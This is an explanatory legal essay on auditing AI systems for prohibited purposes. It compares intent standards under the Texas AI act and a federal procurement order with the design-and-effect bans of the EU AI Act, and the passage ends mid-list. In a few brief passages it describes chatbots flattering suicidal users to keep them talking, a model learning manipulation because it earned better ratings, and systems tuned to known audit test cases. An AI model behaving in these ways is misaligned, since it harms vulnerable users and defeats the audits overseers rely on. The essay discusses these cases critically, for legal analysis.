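# Auditing AI systems for prohibited purposes and assessing developer intent

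## What does it mean to ban an AI system for its purpose?

Some laws ban an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of its purpose. Such a ban makes it unlawful to build, supply or use a system for a purpose such as rejecting job applicants because of their race or age, urging people to hurt themselves, or producing sexual images of someone without their consent. The same software may be legal if its purpose is different. A Texas law that depends on intent took effect on 1 January 2026 as a chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans cover design and safeguards as well as purpose.

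### Purpose, effect and capability

A law can forbid a purpose, an effect or a capability. Carrying a screwdriver down the street is lawful, but in many countries carrying it in order to force open a neighbour's window is an offence because of the purpose. Noise rules forbid an effect, so a bar that plays music above the permitted volume breaks them even if the owner just wanted people to dance. A rule against selling electric bicycles whose motors keep pushing above a set speed bans a capability, so it applies even to a bicycle that has never left the shop.

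The same distinction between capability, effect and purpose applies to AI. An image generator that can draw a realistic naked body has a capability. A real person's face ending up on that body is an effect. A website that advertises undressing classmates in photographs has a purpose. Legislators tend not to ban capability, since lawful uses need it too. In the preamble to its regulation, the European Union expressly left providers free to develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images, and it gave medical anatomical simulations as an example of a use outside the ban.

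### One screening tool, three histories

An invented example shows why purpose is harder to establish than effect. A software company sells employers a tool that reads job applications and passes the promising ones to a recruiter. The tool rejects nearly everyone over 55, including people as qualified as the younger applicants it passes on.

In version A, a programmer added a rule that pushes the score of almost any applicant over 55 below the pass mark, because the company wanted a tool that screens out older people.

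In version B, the company trained the tool on ten years of past hiring decisions instead of writing a rule. The tool learned whatever had separated successful applicants from the rest, including age, because recruiters in those years had quietly avoided people over 55. A tester told the company about the pattern before launch, and the company left it in place.

In version C the training went the same way, and nobody noticed.

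The mechanism in B and C has a real precedent. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that in the 1980s sorted applications with a program trained on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the human selectors had done so. Following the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, Zuiderveen Borgesius lists five ways a system can discriminate unintentionally, and deliberate discrimination as a sixth. One of the unintentional ways is through the choice of what counts as a good employee. For example, a company that rewards punctuality may mark down poorer staff who live further away. Another is through proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, such as graduation year for age.

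This example makes the fairly strong assumption that all three versions of the screening tool give the same output for every applicant. In practice, a handwritten cut-off would often produce an abrupt change in outputs at one birthday, while a learned pattern tends to change gradually with age. But if the old recruiters kept to an informal age limit, a model trained on their decisions can reproduce the abrupt change, and a developer with something to hide can write a rule that changes gradually. Where the outputs match, an inspector who submits applications and records the answers will get identical results from A, B and C, however many applications they submit. This is the central difficulty in enforcing a ban on purposes.

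A law against discriminatory effects (American lawyers speak of "disparate impact") can apply to a neutral-looking system that harms one protected group more than others, however the pattern arose, so it can cover all three versions. A law that prohibits only a discriminatory purpose clearly covers A, but whether it covers B depends on what "intent" means.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

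Criminal law has the most developed vocabulary for describing intent. The Model Penal Code, a template drafted by the American Law Institute in 1962, grades the state of mind behind an act in four levels, and most US states use its classification. The ALI Adviser's *Model Penal Code Section 2.02. General Requirements of Culpability* reproduces the definitions. A person acts purposely, or with intent in ordinary speech, when causing the result is their "conscious object". They act knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. They act negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

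Someone who drills into a shared wall at midnight to wake the neighbours acts with intent. Someone who only wants to put up a shelf but is sure the noise will wake them acts with knowledge. Someone who suspects it might wake them and drills anyway is reckless, and someone who never thinks of the neighbours is negligent.

The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* has nearly the same four grades and ranks them from intent down to criminal negligence. Proof of one grade also counts as proof of any lower grade but not of a higher one, so a prosecutor who has proved knowledge has still not proved intent.

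Version A is a case of intent. Version B is a case of knowledge if the tester reported that the tool rejects nearly everyone over 55, and closer to recklessness if the tester said only that there might be an age problem worth checking. Version C is negligence at most, and only if a reasonable developer would have tested for age.

Intent and knowledge are less sharply distinguished outside criminal law. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a standard American summary of the law of civil wrongs, under which a person who goes ahead knowing that a consequence is substantially certain is treated as having desired it. Version B is intentional on that approach but not on the criminal-law definition, at least without something more, which is most likely to be found in the company's reason for leaving the pattern alone. If the reason was that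 a fix would have delayed the launch by a month, the company tolerated the exclusion of older people. If the reason was that its sales staff had found that clients liked young shortlists, the exclusion had become part of what the company was selling, and version B begins to look like version A without the line of code.

### Whose intent?

The relevant intent is that of people and companies. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, so the useful legal question is which humans should answer for them. There are usually several candidates, because one company trains a large model, another may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), a third may offer it as a service, and a user types the request.

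In the hiring example, the software company is the developer, the employer that runs the tool is the deployer, and the recruiter at the keyboard is the user. Their aims can differ. An employer might buy version C because a competitor's workforce grew younger after the competitor installed it. In that case, the employer has a forbidden purpose even though the developer does not.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that anyone who flatly denies machine intentions underestimates how freely courts already infer and impute intent. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while still holding people responsible for it. The disagreement matters for contracts and accidents, but much less for a ban on purposes, because a system's apparent goals are poor evidence of its maker's. For example, if someone deletes dates of birth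 from the applications, the screening tool might still reject older people based on their graduation years. That looks like persistence, but it could happen in version C as easily as in version A.

Where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the people who designed and ran the AI system behaved reasonably. Otherwise, they argue, the use of AI might entirely escape liability that depends on intention. This argument is persuasive for harms that no human chose, such as a chatbot inventing a criminal record for someone, but it has less force against version A, where a human did choose. They also explain that lawmakers require intent because a stricter rule can deter people from lawful conduct that is close to what is prohibited. They point out that this concern doesn't apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect. It does apply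 to developers, because a firm that cannot tell what is prohibited may withdraw a useful product.

Intent is also harder to assess when the developer is a company, because a company has no mind and acts through many people. According to Gervais and Nay, courts either attribute one employee's state of mind to the company or pool what several employees knew. Sources differ on how widely courts accept pooling. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article from the University of Chicago's law review, reports that most federal appeals circuits have adopted it. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that courts have endorsed it occasionally over more than half a century, and that the US Justice Department prefers not to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

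Pooling also works better for proving knowledge than for proving purpose. Suppose one engineer knows that the tool relies on graduation year and another knows that graduation year tracks age. A court can combine the two facts and find that the company knew the tool relied on a factor that tracks age. But combining them does not create an aim that neither engineer had, although Covington notes that some courts have considered extending the doctrine to intent.

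### Systems with no single purpose

The screening tool does one job, but a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can draft letters, write software and, if asked, rank job applicants. EU law defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (the EU term for a developer) intends, as shown by the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. For a general-purpose model, those documents may describe almost any office task.

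Someone other than the developer can therefore give a system a forbidden purpose after it is built. For example, an employer might write a system prompt (standing instructions that apply before any user types) telling a chatbot to prefer "people with long careers ahead of them". That one sentence turns a general assistant into something close to version A, and the developer may never hear of it.

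The mental state the law requires matters more when a developer has many users. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will ask for something forbidden. Ayres and Balkin make a similar point about defamation, which any reasonable designer would expect some users to attempt. Nearly every large developer would be liable if it were enough to know that misuse will happen somewhere, but hardly any would be if the law required intent. Safeguards are awkward evidence of intent, because a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests has shown both that it did not want the result and that it foresaw it.

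### What an auditor can see

An audit is a structured examination of a system, its records or its makers against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers safety and security at the leading AI companies, describes a qualified party examining an organisation's "activities, records, technologies, and claims". What auditors can conclude depends heavily on what the organisation lets them examine.

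*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual levels of auditor access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and internal activity, and fine-tune it. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. Papers define these terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), for example, counts source code as part of white-box access, so a reader of an audit report should check what the auditor had access to.

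| What the auditor can examine | What it can show about the screening tool |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | People over 55 fail; A, B and C look alike |
| Weights | An age-related pattern in B and C; the rule in A may sit in ordinary code outside the weights |
| Source code and training data | The written rule in A; the old hiring decisions behind B and C |
| Internal records | Who asked for the rule in A; the tester's warning in B |
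| Staff | Why the company ignored the warning in B; whether C's developers really noticed nothing |

Versions B and C can be identical files, so no examination of the model can distinguish them. The only difference is that somebody sent a message and somebody else read it.

Output tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited, which a policy document may describe wrongly. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Together, these points favour tests that the developer cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

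Access to records and staff is harder to get. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and publicly available products. A company's internal auditors should see far more. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites a professional standard of unrestricted access to data, records, systems and personnel. But internal auditors work for the company whose purpose is in doubt. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

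## What must be proved under American laws that turn on intent?

The main American law that turns on intent is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June 2025. *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the second broad state law on AI, after Colorado's. The Texas law applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there, so a developer in Paris with users in Dallas has to obey it. A separate federal rule forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into the language models that government agencies buy.

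The Texas prohibitions are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's business code. The act does not define intent. The Penal Code's definitions are the obvious source, but the Legislature wrote them for crimes, and this act carries only civil penalties. A court might instead borrow the looser civil approach, which treats being practically certain of a result as intending it. The choice of definition could decide the case for version B of the hiring tool, whose developer knew of the age pattern.

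### The act's different wordings

The Legislature did not use a single test of intent throughout the chapter.

| Section | Forbidden aim | Wording | What an investigator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052 | Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" | Encouragement was a goal; nobody need have acted on it |
| 552.056 | Discrimination against a protected class | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" | Discrimination was a goal, and another state or federal law forbids it |
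| 552.055 | Impairing constitutional rights | "sole intent" | The developer or deployer had no other goal |
| 552.057(1) | Child sexual abuse images and unlawful sexual deepfakes | "sole intent" | The developer or distributor had no other goal |
| 552.057(2) | Sexual text conversations in which the system imitates a child | "intentionally develop or distribute" | Unclear (see below) |
| 552.053 | Social scoring, by government bodies only | "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" | The goal, plus actual or possible unfair treatment or loss of rights |

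The incitement clause is narrow because, on the criminal-law definition, knowing what a system does is not the same as aiming at it. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to agree with whatever users tell it, including a user who is thinking about suicide. If the company's staff have read the transcripts, they know what the chatbot does, but their aim was longer conversations. An investigator would need evidence that the encouragement was itself part of the plan, such as a system prompt telling the chatbot to urge users on. The state does have one textual argument, which is that the clause covers developing or deploying a system "in a manner that" aims at encouragement. A court should therefore arguably consider how the company built and ran the system as well as what its executives privately wanted.

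Because the discrimination clause does not contain the word "sole", an employer that wants to cut hiring costs and also keep out older applicants has the forbidden intent. The investigator must also identify a state or federal law that the discrimination would break, because the act does not create a new category of unlawful discrimination.

Lawyers disagree about whether this clause covers hiring. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* concludes that employment uses fall outside the act, because the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, takes the opposite view and warns law firms that screening job candidates with AI exposes them to the act. Driscoll's reading fits the text better, since the discrimination clause protects classes of "persons"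 and never mentions consumers. But the definition may still limit enforcement, because the attorney general can demand records under the act only after a complaint through an online portal that the act describes as being for consumers. The clause may therefore protect rejected job applicants without giving them a clear way to trigger an investigation.

The clause on imitating a child is ambiguous in a different way. "Intentionally" could apply only to developing the system, in which case a developer who intentionally built a general chatbot would be in breach if a user talked it into such a role. It could also apply to the whole phrase, so that the developer must have meant the system to behave this way. The grammar allows both readings, but the second seems more likely in an act built around intent.

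### Why "sole intent" is so hard to prove

A developer with two aims does not have a sole intent. Read literally, section 552.057(1) therefore does not cover any general-purpose image generator, however many sexual deepfakes people make with it, because the developer also wanted it to produce other images, such as landscapes and logos. The developer would fall outside the section even if it knew about the deepfakes, or welcomed the extra subscriptions they brought in.

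The clause is easier to apply to a single-purpose product, such as a website that offers to undress people in photographs. Even there, the operator can say it built the tool for adults who upload pictures of themselves, and can forbid uploading pictures of anyone else in its terms of use. The investigator then has to prove that the stated purpose is a sham, perhaps from advertisements that mention classmates or usage figures showing that hardly anyone uploads their own picture. The operator might also argue that its only aim was to make money. Courts would probably treat that as a motive for the intent and not as a competing intent, since otherwise the clause would never apply to a business.

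An earlier version of the bill would have made this easier. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as State Representative Capriglione introduced it in March 2025, would have required courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when evaluating a system's "primary purpose or function". That sentence fit poorly with the phrase "sole intent", because a system with a primary purpose can also have lesser ones. The Legislature resolved the mismatch by deleting the sentence and keeping the stricter phrase. Courts can presumably still consider marketing, but the statute does not require them to.

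Section 552.055, on constitutional rights, is also hard to apply to private companies, because most rights in the US Constitution restrain only governments and the section expressly does not create or expand any right. To violate the section, a private developer would have to build a system solely to impair a right that, in most cases, only a government can violate. The section may have some use against a public agency or its contractor, but it is hard to think of an ordinary commercial product that it would prohibit.

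### What "by itself" leaves open

Under section 552.056(c), a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate an intent to discriminate. If the attorney general's only evidence is a test showing that the hiring tool rejects nearly everyone over 55, the case fails, which protects the developer in version C.

The words "by itself" also imply that the statistic has some value as evidence, since a legislature that wanted to exclude it could have made it inadmissible. The attorney general can therefore present the rejection rate along with other evidence, such as the programmer's rule in version A or a sales email in version B about clients who like young shortlists. The act does not specify how much other evidence is needed. A developer will argue that this evidence must itself point to a purpose, while the state will argue that a large disparity needs only a little support.

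Driscoll sees a conflict between this clause and another provision, which directs courts to construe the act broadly to promote its purposes. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists four purposes, including protection from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", the language of negligence law. The conflict is probably milder than Driscoll suggests. The first purpose listed is to advance the responsible development of AI, so developers can cite the list as well as the state, and courts usually apply a specific rule about evidence over a general instruction about interpretation. The broad-construction provision is more likely to help the state on open questions, such as how much extra evidence is enough.

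### The cure period and the penalties

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice naming the provisions at issue and then wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, states in writing that it has done so, attaches documents showing how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

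Cure periods are common in rules that people break through oversight, such as the act's requirement that government agencies and health care providers tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. They are an odd fit for a ban on intentional discrimination, which nobody commits through oversight. In version A, the company could write its rule against older applicants, run it until a notice arrives, delete it within 60 days, file the paperwork and pay nothing. The act also offers no remedy to the applicants rejected in the meantime, because it gives private individuals no right to sue.

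When a company does not cure, the penalty depends on what sort of violation the court finds:

| Violation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or breach of a written statement that the company had cured | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

The act does not define which violations are uncurable. Presumably a death that a chatbot encouraged is uncurable and a discriminatory setting in a program is curable, though someone who lost a job because of that setting could argue that correcting it does not cure the harm. The act also does not specify how to count violations. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people and a court treats the tool as one curable violation, the company owes at most $12,000. If the court counts each rejection separately, the company owes between $10 million and $12 million. After a court finds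 a violation, a licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the company's licence and impose up to $100,000 more, but only if the attorney general recommends it.

There is no civil penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. The prohibitions also cover development, and the limit on penalties is worded to cover only actions to collect them, so the attorney general could apparently still seek an injunction against a company building a forbidden system. But outsiders will seldom learn of such a system before its release.

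### Defences and exemptions

The act presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter" and lets the state rebut the presumption, but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. Someone can act carefully and still intend to discriminate, and carelessness about discrimination does not by itself violate the act. The presumption is best understood as a leftover from earlier versions of the bill, and it is hard to predict how a court would apply it. Proving intent would probably also rebut the presumption. Driscoll writes that companies earn it by following a recognised risk framework or by finding violations through their own tests, but the statute gives it to every defendant and covers frameworks and tests in a separate defence.

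Under that defence, a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from a state agency;
- an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards body) or with another recognised framework.

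It is unclear how a company discovers its own intention. The natural case is a large firm whose managers find that one team has built something forbidden. It is harder to say whether the company must then fix the violation. The bill as Capriglione introduced it protected a defendant who "discovers and cures" a violation, while the final act has only "discovers". Under a literal reading, a company could test its hiring tool, find the hidden age rule, leave it running and still escape liability. A court might avoid that result by treating each day of use after the discovery as a new violation. But the deletion of "and cures" gives the defendant a good argument that the Legislature did not intend to require a cure.

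Another defence applies where "another person" uses the defendant's system in a prohibited way. It protects general-purpose developers, who are reasonably worried because they cannot control every customer. Read literally, it could also protect the operator of an undressing website, because the customers are the people who make the images. A court would have to read the defence more narrowly, since the act also forbids distributing a system solely to assist in producing such images, and assisting always involves another person.

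The exemptions for insurers and banks apply only to the discrimination clause. The clause does not cover insurers, or the developers of the AI systems they use, when the insurers provide insurance services under existing laws against unfair discrimination. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the clause if it obeys all federal and state banking laws.

### How a duty of care became a ban on intent

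Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, a draft bill from late 2024, took almost the opposite approach. It required developers, distributors and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that affect decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The draft defined such discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so effects counted as well as aims. Deployers had to assess each system's impact twice a year, and each assessment had to begin with a statement of the system's purpose. Developers had to give deployers a written report on the system's known limitations and risks.

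The draft would easily have covered version B of the hiring tool, and version C too if a reasonable developer would have tested for age. It would also have led companies to create records routinely. The final act requires no assessments, and a company need not describe its system's purpose to the state until the attorney general demands it. Unlike the final act, though, the draft exempted small businesses.

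Capriglione filed the broad version as House Bill 1709 in December 2024. Driscoll describes it as modelled on the Colorado and EU laws, and attributes its failure to industry opposition and the Trump administration's preference for light regulation. Capriglione's replacement in March 2025, House Bill 149, already based liability on intent. It kept some of the older design, including a presumption of reasonable care that at that stage protected only those who had complied with their duties to prevent violations. The Legislature then removed that condition but kept the presumption.

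### Has anyone enforced it?

No suit under the act was publicly known by early December 2026, and Driscoll found no suits or penalties in the act's first six months. The attorney general may still have used the act, because a company that cures the problem after receiving a notice never reaches court, and the act does not require anyone to publish the notice.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general throughout 2026, has sued technology companies under an older consumer protection law, the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, by Bracewell and Syed (2026), whose law firm represented Google against Texas, explains that the act prohibits "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. The state maintains that it need not show that anyone was hurt or relied on the deception. It can therefore compare a company's public claims with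 what its product does, without asking why the company built it that way. Penalties run to $10,000 per violation, or $250,000 where the conduct targeted elderly consumers. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general in other states are also using long-standing laws against AI products in place of new AI statutes.

The clearest test came on 23 October 2026, when Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton's office accused the company of harms that included people "encouraged into suicide". That phrase is close to the wording of the act's incitement clause, but the suit does not rely on the clause. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the Deceptive Trade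 Practices Act and one under a state law on children's safety online.

The state's allegations suggest why. Paxton's office said that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the dangers", and the petition, as quoted in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026), alleges a "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Texas and the world". These statements accuse OpenAI of knowledge and carelessness, but the incitement clause would require an allegation that OpenAI wanted users to harm themselves. Other possible reasons include the 60-day wait and that some of the conduct may have come before the act took effect. OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported the filing.

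Klibanoff also notes that Texas had taken no action against Elon Musk over Grok, a chatbot that users had prompted to make sexual deepfakes, while California had opened an investigation. The "sole intent" clause would be hard to use against Grok because the chatbot has many lawful uses. But Musk was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, so the act's wording is not the only possible explanation for Texas's inaction.

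Nathan Johnson, who won the November election for attorney general, takes office in January 2027. In an interview reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), he named consumer protection among the office's most urgent priorities. This suggests the office will use the older law more, though it could still bring a first case under the new one.

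### The federal rule on ideological judgments

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", concerns factual accuracy. Only the second, "ideological neutrality", depends on intent. It says that developers shall not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

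The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* lists the memorandum as in force and due to lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it.

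Vendors show compliance mostly through disclosure. The executive order lets them meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and directs agencies to avoid requiring its weights where practicable. The memorandum also requires documentation and a way for users to send feedback, according to GovWhitePapers' *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must also measure political bias in their models and disclose the results. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* says that compliance is material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and that agencies can terminate a contract for breach.

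Intent is easier to prove under the order than in Texas, where the state must show that a company meant to discriminate, which companies rarely plan to do. Developers deliberately shape how their models answer contested questions, and several publish the instructions they use. If a developer tells its model to present both sides of the abortion debate but only one side of the debate over vaccines and autism, the instruction shows the intent. The dispute will be over whether that choice is "ideological", and the order gives no neutral way to settle it. The ban on encoding judgments doesn't cover a slant that the model picked up from its training data without anyone wanting it, although the bias measurements might reveal it.

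Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is more serious for a rule about intent, because a vendor that has deliberately slanted its model chooses which tests to run and writes up the results. Its disclosures are therefore least reliable in the cases the rule is meant to catch.

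### Do intent standards let careless developers escape?

Critics object that intent standards reward companies for not testing. Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. One tests its tool, finds that it marks down older applicants and delays the launch to fix it. The other never tests. Under the Texas act neither is liable, and the second company has saved the cost of testing and reached the market first. The 2024 draft would have held that company responsible for a foreseeable risk. The defence for violations found by testing weakens the incentive a little, because it reassures companies that worry about what their tests might reveal. It doesn't change the incentive for a company that is content not to know, since that company has no violation to defend. This problem gives practical support to Ayres and Balkin's case for judging developers by whether they behaved reasonably.

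Defenders reply that developers should not be liable for outcomes they did not seek. The National Law Review describes the Texas approach as clear and potentially easier to implement than risk-based rules. Driscoll also sees a political advantage. In December 2025, President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that mandate bias testing or compel changes to truthful outputs. The Texas act does neither, so it may outlast stricter laws.

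The claim of clarity is partly right, because a company with no wish to discriminate can be fairly confident that it is obeying the act. That confidence is very useful to a small firm without a legal department. Enforcement is less clear, because the attorney general must prove what the company intended, using evidence that the company mostly controls.

How much this matters depends on what other laws apply. Careless developers in Texas can still be liable under federal employment law, which restricts hiring tools with discriminatory effects, and under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which covers companies that promise safety they do not deliver. The criticism is strongest where neither kind of law applies. For example, a company could release an image generator with no filter against sexual deepfakes, promise nothing about safety and tell its users to obey the law. The company would have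 made no false claim, and because the generator also produces other images, such as landscapes, the company would not have "sole intent".

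## What must be proved under European and British laws that look at design and effect?

An image generator with no filter against sexual deepfakes can fall outside the Texas act because its developer also wanted it to draw landscapes. In the European Union (EU), supplying a generator that readily makes such images has been unlawful since 2 December 2026, whatever the developer wanted. The ban is one of two additions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 lists the practices the EU considers too harmful to allow.

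The eight original bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Most cover both supplying and using a system in the EU. Unlike the Texas prohibitions, they do not cover development. A company that experiments with a manipulative chatbot in its laboratory breaches Article 5 only when it releases the chatbot or puts it to use.

### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) uses the same phrase to ban systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances.

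Because an effect is enough, an authority can prove a breach without proving that anyone wanted the distortion. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot pushes some users into exercising without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the developer breaches the ban unless it took appropriate precautions.

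The Commission reads "purposefully" as describing the technique, although the word seems to require intent. A technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so. On this reading, a system can use a purposefully manipulative technique that no human chose. It might have learned the technique from training data full of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rated its answers earned it better ratings.

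A company facing a fine would have a decent argument against this. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and a narrow reading of "purposefully" would require that someone had the purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The argument would be weaker in a case about deception, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply.

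Even without intent, the authority has a good deal to prove:

- the system used one of the listed techniques;
- the technique substantially reduced people's ability to make an informed decision, or was likely to, and so led them to do something they would not otherwise have done;
- that behaviour caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission looks at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises will not usually count as significant harm, but the harm from a chatbot that encourages self-harm will.

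Under the Texas incitement clause, the developer of the companion chatbot that learned to agree with a suicidal user could argue that it only wanted longer conversations. That defence fails under Article 5(1)(a), and the Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The developer could still dispute causation by arguing that the user was already depressed for unrelated reasons. The Commission accepts that harm does not count if it comes from outside factors that the developer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The authority could reply that a companion app will foreseeably attract some people in distress. The authority also doesn't have to wait for a death, because reasonably likely harm is enough.

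In practice this comes close to a negligence standard. The Commission asks whether the developer or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures. If a developer took such measures, incidental manipulation falls outside the ban.

The ban on exploiting vulnerable people is slightly easier to enforce. The authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because children and other vulnerable people already have less of that ability. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that gives children virtual praise for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can be lonely, though the manipulation ban may cover a system that exploits it.

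What a company knows can still decide a case about bias. If biased training data makes a system treat poor people worse, the Commission would not automatically treat that as exploitation. It would do so if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely and takes no appropriate steps to correct it. Versions B and C of the hiring tool differ in the same way, because a tester had reported the age pattern in B and nobody had noticed it in C.

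The hiring tool itself probably falls outside both bans in all three versions, because rejecting an application does not distort the applicant's behaviour. In the EU, discrimination law and the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems cover the tool. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### Inferring emotions at work, and general-purpose systems

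Other bans in Article 5 apply to specific uses, and some require no proof of harm. One bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that uses software to find out which of its call-centre staff are angry breaches this ban even if no one is harmed. The employer's motive matters only if it is medical or concerns safety. A supplier's contract that forbids this use is no defence either.

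The supplier is in a different position if its product has many uses. The European Commission accepts that the supplier of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions may not know where customers will use it. The Commission expects the supplier to exclude the banned use in its terms, explain the ban in the instructions and act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking the ban.

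The Commission expects more of developers when they control the harmful behaviour, as with a manipulative chatbot. Developers should not release general-purpose systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. They should also build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. For auditors, "verifiable" implies that developers should be able to show that their safeguards work. Any monitoring of customers must not cover everything they do.

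### The 2026 bans on sexual images

One of the two new bans concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. Each ban has one test for developers and another for deployers.

A developer breaches the bans by supplying a system in either of these situations:

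- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
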